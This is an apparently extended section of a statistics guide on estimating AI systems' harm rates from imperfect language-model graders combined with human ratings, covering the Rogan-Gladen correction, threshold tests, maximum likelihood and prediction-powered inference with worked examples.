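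All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large such biases are in practice. The regression doesn't replace the table of errors, because a grader with ten misses and ten false flags has the same overall rate as the human raters, and its β₁ would be zero.

Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale as negligible. If human raters flag 5% of outputs as harmful, a grader that differs from them by no more than this could flag anywhere from 4.2% to 5.9%. An evaluator who needs more accuracy should set a narrower margin.

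### Results by system and by language

Pooled results can hide a group of outputs on which the grader works badly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports 86% agreement between GPT-4o and a human annotator on 400 outputs, with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa was between 0.82 and 1.00 for five of the seven models that produced the outputs, but only moderate for the other two. A comparison between either of those two and the other five would be less reliable than the pooled figure suggests.

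The language of the responses can matter just as much. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same 3,150 responses from a Llama model, about 315 in each of ten languages. Overall, the shares that the two graders called unsafe differed by only 1.9 percentage points. In English, GPT-4o called 9 responses unsafe and Claude called 8. In Korean, Claude called 49 unsafe, over 40% more than GPT-4o's 34. An evaluator who had compared the graders only in English would not have expected this difference.

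In Swahili, the comparison between the graders also depends on whether the evaluator counts invalid responses. Both graders could label a response "invalid" if it was incoherent or irrelevant, and GPT-4o did so for 94 Swahili responses and Claude for 71. As a share of all responses, their unsafe rates were nearly equal, at 41% for GPT-4o and 42% for Claude. Excluding the invalid responses raises the rates to 59% and 55%, which makes GPT-4o the stricter grader. English had no invalid responses, so its rates are the same either way.

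These figures compare one grader with another, so they can't show which is right. Zhang and colleagues did compare GPT-4o with human raters on 300 responses. GPT-4o rated 150 of them unsafe, and the human raters rated 136 unsafe. But the paper reports only totals pooled across languages, and with 30 responses per language, the 95% confidence interval for a single language's rate near 50% would extend about 18 points either way. For the languages with the least training data, the raters read machine translations, which may have hidden some of the problems that make those languages hard to grade.

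### Before the grader enters service

UK AISI advises testing a grader for its specific task, which in monitoring means the systems, languages and kinds of prompt it will score. The evaluator should fix the model version, prompt, threshold and maximum text length before the final test, and run that test on ratings that were not used to tune them. Gao's graders had a maximum text length of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so they would have missed any harmful content later in a response.

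How the evaluator draws the sample also affects the results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sampled 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had labeled unsafe and 100 that it had labeled safe. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the human ratings on 93% of them, and 13 of its 14 errors were missed harm. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flagged, was 88% in this sample. But if GPT-4o-mini flagged 10% of all responses and made errors at the same rates within each group, the true harm rate would be about 22% and its sensitivity only 46%, because 90% of responses would be in the group labeled safe, where all the missed harm is. The evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample or by weighting each group by its share of all responses.

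The evaluator should report all four counts from the comparison with human ratings, along with sensitivity, specificity and bias, each with its interval, and should repeat this for every system and language that will have its own published rate. If a language has only five harmful responses and the grader catches four, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 38% to 96%, so the evaluator must either collect more ratings in that language or not publish a separate rate for it.

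Some further checks need no new human ratings. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and a preference for long answers among the known weaknesses of language-model graders. The evaluator can run the grader twice on the same responses, then again with a reworded rubric and with harmless padding added to them, and count how many verdicts change. The evaluator also needs a rule for missing verdicts. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no verdict for 8 of 200 responses. If such gaps are more common among harmful responses, ignoring them would lower the measured harm rate.

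The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing the results, based on how the grader will be used. The grader in the running example would fail as a replacement for human ratings, because it overstates a harm rate of 5% by at least 1.5 percentage points. It is good enough to supplement them, because its flag rate changes by about three quarters as much as the real harm rate does, and the evaluator has measured its errors well enough to start correcting for them.

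## Correcting the flag rate with the grader's known error rates

In the running example, the grader flags 8.0% of the 20,000 responses that nobody has rated, and the human-rated sample shows how often it is wrong. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to combine these two pieces of information when screening people for a disease with an imperfect test. Because such a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, the share of people who test positive can differ from the share who are ill. Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to automated graders.

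The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the flag rate:

flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the harm rate gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × harm rate,

and solving for the harm rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

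The numerator subtracts the flags that a completely harmless system would get, which is 4% of responses here. The denominator is Youden's J. In the example, the corrected harm rate is

(0.080 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.040 / 0.76 = 5.3%.

The correction removes almost all of the three-point gap between the flag rate and the human ratings. It assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the 20,000 responses as on the 1,000. That assumption is reasonable here because the evaluator drew the 1,000 at random from the same system's responses.

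### Where the uncertainty comes from

All three inputs are estimates, so the corrected rate inherits error from each. To find out how much, the evaluator works out how far the corrected rate moves when one input changes slightly, squares that slope, multiplies it by the input's variance and adds up the results. Statisticians call this the delta method. With f for the flag rate among n responses, h for the corrected harm rate, and m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses in the human-rated sample, the variance is

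[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + h² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J².

| Input | Its standard error | Slope | Resulting error in the harm rate | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (20,000 responses) | 0.19 points | 1/J = 1.32 | 0.25 points | 8% |
| Specificity (950 harmless) | 0.64 points | (1 − h)/J = 1.25 | 0.79 points | 74% |
| Sensitivity (50 harmful) | 5.7 points | −h/J = −0.07 | 0.39 points | 18% |
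| Together | | | 0.92 points | 100% |

Sensitivity is by far the least certain input, but an error in it affects only the 5% of responses that are harmful, while an error in specificity affects the other 95%. Scoring more responses with the grader would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 0.88 points.

The standard error of 0.92 points is larger than the 0.69 points from the 1,000 human ratings alone, even with 20,000 extra scores. This is because the correction uses the human ratings only to measure the grader's error rates, and leaves out the direct evidence that 5.0% of a random sample was harmful.

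Some algebra in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes this easier to see. If the evaluator puts the sample's own flag rate of 7.8% into the formula, the answer is exactly the human-rated 5.0%. The corrected rate can therefore be written as

5.0% + (8.0% − 7.8%) / 0.76 = 5.3%.

The grader's scores affect the estimate only through the gap between the two flag rates. If the sample happened to contain unusually many harmful responses, its flag rate would also be high, and the gap would usefully lower the estimate. But the sample's flag rate also varies with the number of false flags, which is unrelated to harm, and dividing by 0.76 magnifies that noise. Prediction-powered inference gives the gap a smaller weight, which would work better. The Rogan-Gladen formula has the advantage of not requiring the human-rated sample to have the same harm rate as the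 responses being measured.

### Small denominators and impossible answers

A grader with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 70% has a J of 0.2. The correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by five, so a flag rate that is one percentage point too high makes the estimated harm rate five points too high. J, the denominator of the correction, is also an estimate, and when it is close to zero, a small error in it can change the estimated harm rate by a factor of several. When J is zero, the grader flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, and no formula can recover the harm rate from its flags.

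Fiedler gives a real example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Graders saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. On the law questions, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.18 when grading responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large passed 70% of the responses, although only 31% were correct. The corrected estimate was 22%, much closer to the truth, but its 95% interval ran from 0% to 50%. Correcting a poor grader's bias is possible, but the result may be too uncertain to use.

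The formula can also return a harm rate below 0% or above 100%. If the grader in the example flagged 3.5% of another system's responses, the corrected rate would be (0.035 − 0.040) / 0.76 = −0.7%. A negative rate does not necessarily mean something has gone wrong. The 4% false-flag rate is estimated from 38 mistakes among 950 responses, so the true rate could well be 3%, and a very safe system could then get fewer flags than the evaluator expects from false alarms alone. Similarly, the corrected rate is above 100% when the flag rate exceeds the estimated sensitivity.

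Negative estimates will be fairly common for safe systems. At a true harm rate of 1%, the standard error in the example would be about 0.85 points, compared with 0.31 points for a thousand human ratings alone, and roughly one estimate in eight would be negative. Lee and colleagues replace impossible values with 0 or 1, which is sensible for a published figure. An evaluator who plans to average several rounds should keep the negative values, because replacing them with 0 would raise the average.

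### An interval that allows for few ratings

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate, which here gives 3.5% to 7.1%. Like the simple interval for a single percentage, it is too narrow when the counts are small and the grader makes few or no errors.

Lee and colleagues use an interval from veterinary epidemiology that avoids this. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the harmful responses, and the same to the harmless ones, so a grader that caught five out of five harmful responses would count as catching six out of seven. They also add about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the main set, recalculate everything, and shift the centre of the interval slightly to allow for the uncertainty in the denominator. In the running example, the shift is 0.1 percentage points and the interval runs from 3.5% to 7.2%. The adjustment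 matters little with 1,000 ratings, but it requires no extra ratings.

The corrected interval was tested on simulated data, with a grader whose sensitivity was 90% and specificity 70%. Each run had 1,000 test responses and 200 human-rated ones, with 10,000 runs for each of 21 true rates between 0 and 1. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every true rate. The interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. However, the 200 human-rated responses were split evenly between the two labels, which would not happen in a random sample from a system with a 5% harm rate.

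They also tried it on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. They estimated each model's win rate, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the votes to measure its errors. For the six models, the interval contained the win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. But the intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide, which would be useless for estimating a harm rate of 5%.

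### How to split the human ratings

If the evaluator can choose how many harmful and harmless responses go into the human-rated sample, some splits give a narrower interval than others. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of

harmless / harmful ≈ (1/f − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)).

They suggest roughly estimating sensitivity and specificity from a pilot with about ten harmful and ten harmless responses. In the running example, the ratio of harmless to harmful responses is 11.5 × √(0.04/0.20) = 5.1, so 1,000 ratings would cover 837 harmless and 163 harmful responses.

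This split would lower the standard error only from 0.92 to 0.91 points. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%, so it is only approximate at 80%. Minimising the variance directly gives about 900 harmless and 100 harmful responses, with a standard error of 0.90 points. The random sample is close to that, with 950 and 50. An equal split would raise the standard error to 1.13 points, because it would include too few harmless responses to estimate the specificity precisely.

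Nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have rated them, so finding 163 harmful ones by random sampling would take more than 3,000 ratings. Picking them from the responses the grader flagged would be quicker, but the evaluator would greatly overestimate the grader's sensitivity unless they adjusted for the selection.

### When the correction beats human ratings alone

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate has a smaller variance than the same number of human ratings used directly. Suppose that the grader has scored an unlimited number of responses and that its sensitivity and specificity both equal q. With many human ratings, the correction wins when

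h(1 − h) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

The left side is largest when half of all responses are harmful, and it shrinks quickly as harm becomes rare. At q = 90%, the correction only helps for harm rates between 17% and 83%. For it to help at a harm rate of 5%, q must be almost 96%, and at a harm rate of 1%, q must be 99%. When q is below about 85%, the correction doesn't help at any harm rate.

Sensitivity and specificity differ in the running example, so the comparison has to use the full variance formula. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, specificity would need to exceed about 98.05%, which means the grader could wrongly flag at most 18 of the 950 harmless responses. It wrongly flagged 38. When harm is rare, an evaluator who has a fresh random sample of human ratings for every system should therefore not use this correction as the main estimate unless the grader almost never raises a false alarm.

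### Error rates borrowed from another system

The correction is most tempting when the evaluator has no ratings for a new system and reuses the error rates measured on an old one. This is safe if the grader treats both systems' responses alike. If it doesn't, Fiedler shows that the corrected rate is off by

[ h × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − h) × (change in specificity) ] / J,

where J is the old system's. Suppose that specificity in the running example fell from 96% to 94% on a new system that was just as harmful as the old one. The flag rate would rise to 9.7%, and the correction would turn a true harm rate of 5% into 7.5%. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would only produce an answer of 4.3%. When harm is rare, a small change in specificity does far more damage than a large one in sensitivity.

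Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by five points. When the grader's error rates on one model were reused for the other, the intervals missed the true difference too often, even when J was moderate and differed between the models by only 0.05. With a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected estimate was further from the true difference than the uncorrected one, and its interval contained the true difference less often.

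In the MMLU-Pro results, Mistral Large's verdicts reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, so Gemma was 4.8 points better. Mistral Large graded Qwen's reasoning far more accurately than Gemma's, with a J of 0.38 against 0.09, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After correction with Qwen's error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using error rates measured separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better.

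Checking whether J differs between the models would have caught the problem in biology but not a milder version in mathematics. There, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma between 3 and 16 points behind. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between systems as warning signs, not as a pass mark, and recommends publishing both with intervals.

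These graders were worse than the one in the running example, where J is 0.76, and judging reasoning without the answer may be harder than spotting harm. But the bias formula applies to good graders too, as the two-point fall in specificity shows. The only direct check on a grader's error rates for a new system is a small set of human ratings for that system.

### Deciding whether the harm rate is below a limit

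Developers and regulators often need a decision more than an estimate. Suppose that a system may only be released if its harm rate is below 7%. The raw flag rate of 8.0% would block the release. The corrected rate of 5.3% is below the limit, but the evaluator has to allow for chance. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the corrected rate plus 1.645 standard errors:

5.3% + 1.645 × 0.92 = 6.8%.

The system passes, though not by much.

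*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal test. The test assumes that the harm rate is at or above the limit, and passes the system only if the observed flag rate would be surprisingly low in that case. The main danger is passing a system over the limit, and the evaluator sets the acceptable chance of that in advance, usually at 5%.

The test first converts the limit on harm into a limit on flags. With a 7% harm rate, this grader would be expected to flag 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.07 = 9.32% of responses. It then subtracts a margin for chance. With L for the limit on harm and F for the limit on flags, the system passes if its flag rate is below

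F − 1.645 × √( F(1 − F)/n + L² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ).

In the example, this threshold is 8.10%, just above the observed 8.0%. The system would have failed if the grader had flagged 1,621 responses instead of 1,600.

The last two terms under the root account for the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Leaving them out would give a much more lenient threshold of 8.98%. A system with a harm rate of exactly 7% would then pass about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

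Allowing for this uncertainty makes it harder for safe systems to pass. If the true harm rate is 5%, the system in the running example has about a 66% chance of passing, compared with 84% if the test used only the 1,000 human ratings. The system would almost always pass if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "Oracle Gap", and prove that it never disappears with a finite number of human ratings. Under their condition, a grader with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above roughly 98.5% in this example to beat human ratings alone.

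The experiments support the theory. They began with simulated data, using a 25% limit, 100 human ratings and 10,000 grader scores. The next experiments used two sets of online comments, which small language models classified as toxic or hateful, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. The last used SafeRLHF, a collection of model responses with human safety labels, to evaluate Alpaca-7B with two Llama models as graders. The test kept wrongful passes at about 5% throughout. It passed more of the acceptable systems than a test using human ratings alone when the grader was good, and fewer when the grader was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than either.

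Feng and colleagues say the 5% guarantee holds for finite samples, but the bound in their theorem includes an extra error term. That term shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, counted separately for harmful and harmless responses. They acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety monitoring. The test is probably adequate with 50 harmful responses, but with five it would be the wrong test, and an exact method for small counts would be safer.

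### Fitting the harm rate and the error rates together

Maximum likelihood estimates the harm rate and the grader's two error rates together, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula needs the error rates to be estimated first. It finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* applies this method to graders. The running example has six counts, which are the four cells of the human-rated table (40, 10, 38 and 912) and the 1,600 flagged and 18,400 unflagged responses that nobody rated. The log-likelihood is the sum of each count multiplied by the logarithm of its probability. For example, the 40 harmful responses that the grader flagged add 40 × log(harm rate × sensitivity), and the 1,600 unrated flagged responses add 1,600 × log(flag rate), with the flag rate written out as in the identity above.

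The total is highest at a harm rate of 5.1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. The standard error of the harm rate is about 0.55 percentage points, lower than the 0.92 for the Rogan-Gladen estimate because the likelihood also uses the share of harmful responses in the human-rated sample.

The paper's own contribution is to restrict the search to ranges for sensitivity and the false-flag rate calculated from the human ratings, by default 75% intervals. This prevents the fit from producing implausible error rates when there are few ratings. In the running example, the ranges would be about 72% to 85% for sensitivity and 3.4% to 4.8% for the false-flag rate. The unrestricted fit already lies inside both, so the restriction does not change the result.

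On toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, the restricted fit reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unrestricted and prediction-powered methods. Collecting roughly a tenth more human ratings would have a similar effect. Fitting separate error rates according to the grader's confidence in each response reduced the error further, by up to about 23% on the comments and over 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when there were few human ratings.

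The ranges can also introduce bias if they exclude the true error rates. For fixed values, the paper proves that this bias remains no matter how much data the evaluator collects. When harm is rare, the bias comes mainly from mistakes in the false-flag rate, which at a harm rate of 5% matter 19 times as much as equal mistakes in sensitivity. The proofs don't cover ranges calculated from the same ratings used in the fit, so the case for using those ranges rests on the experiments. The experiments mostly measure squared error, which doesn't measure how often a system over the limit would pass.

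The four methods give these results for the 7% limit:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | One-sided 95% upper bound | Below 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 8.0% | 0.19 points | 8.3% | No |
| 1,000 human ratings alone | 5.0% | 0.69 points | 6.1% | Yes |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.3% | 0.92 points | 6.8% | Yes |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.1% | 0.55 points | 6.0% | Yes |

The evaluator should choose the method and the limit before seeing the results. An evaluator who calculates several bounds and publishes the lowest would pass unsafe systems more than 5% of the time. The same can happen if the evaluator compares several graders on the human-rated sample and then uses that sample to correct the best one's flag rate. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the grader on separate ratings, or tightening the test to allow for the number of graders tried.

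## Combining grader scores with paired human ratings

The Rogan-Gladen estimate for the running example was less precise than an estimate from the 1,000 human ratings alone, because it gave too much weight to the gap between the grader's flag rates in the rated and unrated responses. The evaluator can choose a smaller weight. The grader's score then serves as what survey statisticians call an auxiliary variable, a quantity that is cheap to collect, known for every response, and correlated with the quantity of interest, which is expensive to collect.

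### From survey sampling to PPI

Suppose a forester wants the average timber volume of 20,000 trees. Measuring a tree is slow, but guessing its volume by eye takes seconds, so the forester guesses all of them and measures a few hundred. This is called double sampling. The difference estimator takes the average guess over all the trees and adds the average difference between measured and guessed volume (measured minus guessed) on the measured trees. The regression estimator also fits a line relating measured volume to guessed volume, so a guess that is one unit higher might add only half a unit to the estimated volume.

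People who run computer simulations call this method control variates. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, they subtract a multiple of a correlated quantity whose average they already know. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied the method to language systems in 2018, combining human judgements with the automatic text metrics of the time. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) reports that this reduced the number of human judgements needed by only around 10%.

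Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. PPI accepts predictions from any model, without assumptions about how it works, and also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. Later that year, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added a weight that adapts to the quality of the predictions. A harm rate is an average, and for an average, PPI is the difference estimator and PPI++ is in effect the regression estimator.

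### The plain difference

For a harm rate, the PPI estimate is

flag rate among unrated responses + average residual in the human-rated sample.

With a yes-or-no grader, the residual is the human rating minus the grader's verdict, each coded 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the running example it is +1 for the 10 misses, −1 for the 38 false flags and 0 for the other 952 responses. The average is −0.028, so the estimate is

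0.080 − (0.078 − 0.050) = 5.2%.

The combined estimate can be unbiased even if the grader is inaccurate, but the human-rated sample must be representative of the responses being measured. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a core assumption, along with the requirement that the prediction model, here the grader, was not trained on the same ratings. If people rate some kinds of response more often than others, the averages must be weighted to correct for this. Ratings from an earlier round can be used only if the grader's errors have stayed the same.

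With Y for the human rating, G for the grader's verdict, n rated responses and N unrated ones, the variance is

Var(G)/N + Var(Y − G)/n = 0.0736/20,000 + 0.0472/1,000,

which gives a standard error of 0.71 points. The human ratings alone have a standard error of 0.69 points, so using the grader has made the estimate slightly worse. Subtracting the verdicts removed the variation from the 40 harmful responses that the grader caught, but the 38 false flags put nearly all of it back. The variance of the residuals is 0.0472, and the variance of the ratings themselves is 0.0475.

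Song and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the two variances. It implies that plain PPI beats human ratings alone only if

Cov(Y, G) / Var(G) > ½ × (1 + n/N).

The left side is the slope of a line fitted through the ratings. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. Here that is 51.3% − 1.1% = 50.2%, which is below the right side, 52.5%. So an evaluator who uses plain PPI would do better to ignore the grader if about half or fewer of its flags are right.

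Safe systems easily fall below that threshold. At a harm rate of 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 17% of the grader's flags would be correct. Plain PPI would have a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, more than twice the 0.31 from the human ratings alone.

### Choosing the weight

PPI++ multiplies the gap between the two flag rates by a weight λ:

estimate = human-rated harm rate + λ × (flag rate among unrated responses − flag rate in the human-rated sample).

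The two flag rates have the same expected value, so the gap is zero on average, and adding any fixed multiple of it introduces no bias. The weight only affects the variance:

[ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, G) + λ² (1 + n/N) Var(G) ] / n.

The middle term is the benefit of using the gap, and the last term is the noise that it adds. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(Y, G) / [ (1 + n/N) Var(G) ].

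In the running example, Cov(Y, G) is the share of responses that both parties call harmful minus the product of their separate rates, 0.040 − 0.050 × 0.078 = 0.0361. Var(G) is 0.078 × 0.922 = 0.0719. The weight is 0.0361 / (1.05 × 0.0719) = 0.48, and the estimate is

5.0% + 0.48 × (8.0% − 7.8%) = 5.1%,

with a standard error of 0.55 points and a 95% interval from 4.0% to 6.2%.

Four of the estimates for the running example differ only in the weight they put on the same 0.2-point gap. The last column shows how many human ratings would give the same standard error without a grader.

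| Method | Weight on the gap | Estimate | Standard error | Worth in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 5.0% | 0.69 points | 1,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 5.1% | 0.55 points | about 1,570 |
| PPI | 1 | 5.2% | 0.71 points | about 930 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J = 1.32 | 5.3% | 0.92 points | about 560 |

The tuned estimate amounts to applying the rates of harm people found in the sample to the full set of 21,000 responses. People confirmed 51.3% of the flags in the sample and found harm in 1.1% of the unflagged responses. Applying those rates to the 1,678 flagged and 19,322 unflagged responses in the full set gives about 1,070 harmful responses, or 5.1%.

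Calculating λ from the same ratings introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. It is negligible with 1,000 ratings, but less so with 50.

### How much a grader is worth

Putting the best weight back into the variance formula gives

Var(Y)/n × [ 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) ],

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ratings. In the example ρ is 0.62 and ρ² is 0.38. With an unlimited number of grader scores, each human rating would be worth 1/(1 − ρ²) = 1.62 ratings, so 1,000 would do the work of about 1,620. The 20,000 scores already deliver 1,570 of those, and even 2,000 would deliver about 1,340. Past that point, the evaluator gains more from a better grader or from more human ratings than from more scores.

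For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared correlation is

ρ² = J² × h(1 − h) / [ f(1 − f) ],

with J for Youden's J, h for the harm rate and f for the flag rate. The evaluator can use this to compare possible improvements. If the grader in the example caught every harmful response and still wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones, the 1,000 ratings would be worth about 2,080. If it still missed one in five but wrongly flagged only 1%, they would be worth about 2,500. If the grader stayed the same and the system improved to a harm rate of 1%, ρ² would fall to 0.13 and the ratings would be worth only 1,140.

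A high agreement rate does not guarantee any of this. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can have exactly the right flag rate, and any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%, yet have no correlation with the human ratings.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested the method on R-Judge, which contains 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labelled safe or risky. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled about 65.5% of them risky, and the experts about 52.5%. The correlation between the grader's and experts' labels was 0.59, close to the one in the running example. In 1,000 repetitions with 100 expert labels and 468 grader-only conversations, PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, despite the grader's 13-point bias. The 100 expert labels gave about as much precision as 143 would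 have without the grader. The variance formula predicts 140, so it was accurate here, although a risk rate near 50% is an easier case than most safety monitoring.

### Why no other weighting does better

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods using a lower limit from statistical theory on the variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. The estimator that reaches this limit replaces each grader score with the expected human rating for responses with that score, averages these expected ratings over all responses, and adds the average difference between actual and expected ratings on the human-rated responses.

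A yes-or-no grader has only two possible scores, each with one expected human rating. A straight line passes through any two points, so PPI++ can reproduce the best possible mapping from scores to ratings with a single weight. Maximum likelihood also reaches the limit, which is why it gave the same 5.1% and 0.55 points in the running example.

Chen and colleagues also prove that plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. The variance is a parabola in the weight, lowest at the best λ, which is at most 1. As the table shows, PPI uses a weight of 1 and Rogan-Gladen uses a larger weight, 1/J, so Rogan-Gladen is further from the minimum.

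The proof applies when the human-rated responses are a random sample of the responses being measured. If the two groups have different harm rates, PPI would be biased, but Rogan-Gladen might not be.

In the simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. But the simulations only covered harm rates of at least 10% and graders with a specificity of at most 80%, so these figures don't apply when the grader is good and harm is rare.

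Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a random tenth of the votes as the human ratings. As predicted, PPI++ gave the narrowest 90% intervals (27 to 30 percentage points wide), followed by PPI (35 to 44) and Rogan-Gladen (76 to 96). However, the usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points, so even PPI++ did not improve on using only the human votes. The graders' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, which near a 50% win rate means a squared correlation with the human votes of about 0.2 at most.

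### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues consider every unbiased estimator that uses n human ratings, the grader's verdicts on the same responses, and N further verdicts. They show that the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, equals the variance of optimally tuned PPI. So no such estimator can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

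They then show that the ceiling is at most two when the grader is worse at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. This result requires the grader's agreement with the true labels to be at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's score. In a safety evaluation, that score is the share of safe responses, so the upper bound on agreement means that the grader makes at least as many errors as there are harmful responses.

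The grader's errors are its false flags and its misses, and the harmful responses are the ones it correctly flags and the ones it misses. Misses count toward both totals, so there are at least as many errors as harmful responses exactly when there are at least as many false flags as correct ones. This means that at most half the flags are correct.

Let h be the share of all responses that are harmful, and P the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Human ratings of flagged responses have variance P(1 − P), which is at least P/2 because P is at most one half. The same argument applies to unflagged responses, whose harmful share is below one half. Averaged over both groups, the variance left after accounting for the grader's verdict is at least h/2. The ratings' total variance is h(1 − h), which is less than h, so the verdict removes less than half of it. No estimator can therefore make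 one human rating worth more than two used without the grader.

Dorner and colleagues use a longer derivation, maximising the formula for ρ² over its inputs one at a time. Their derivation also shows that a grader gets close to the limit only when it catches every harmful response, makes exactly as many false flags as correct ones, and harm is very rare.

The grader in the running example narrowly fails to meet the condition. It agrees with people on 95.2% of responses, and 95.0% are safe. Equivalently, it has 40 correct flags and 38 false ones. Dorner and colleagues also cover graders that are slightly too accurate to meet the condition. If the grader's error rate is ε times the harm rate, with ε no greater than 1, the ceiling is 2/ε. Here ε is 48/50 = 0.96, so the ceiling is 2.08, well above the actual value of 1.62. The interval for the share of flags that are correct runs from 40% to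 62%, which includes 50%, so we can't tell from this sample whether the grader meets the condition.

The phrase "worse at the task" suits exam questions, where a weaker model marks a stronger one, but it is misleading for safety, where even a very good grader can meet the condition because harm is rare. For a system with a harm rate of 0.47%, a grader with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above 99.6% to avoid the limit. Most evaluators of very safe systems can expect to save less than half of their human ratings, and often far less.

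In the experiments, mainly on MMLU exam questions and MT-Bench expert preferences between chatbots, the ceiling stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Graders have improved since then, but so have the systems they evaluate, and the ceiling depends on how often the grader errs compared with how often the evaluated system fails.

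### Using graded scores

The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) depends on the score the grader reports, so a more informative score raises the limit. Many graders can give a probability or a mark out of ten, while a yes-or-no verdict discards the difference between a confident flag and a doubtful one. Dorner and colleagues tested this by using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to exam answers instead of its chosen answer. The saving rose for every model tested, but stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

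Suppose the grader in the running example gives a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5, and the human-rated sample divides as follows.

| Grader's score | Responses | Rated harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 92 | 6 | 6.5% |
| Below 0.1 | 830 | 4 | 0.5% |

The totals for flagged and unflagged responses are the same as before. If the evaluator replaces each score with the share of responses in its band that are harmful, ρ² rises from 0.38 to 0.53, the standard error falls to 0.48 points, and the 1,000 ratings give about the same precision as 2,020 human ratings alone.

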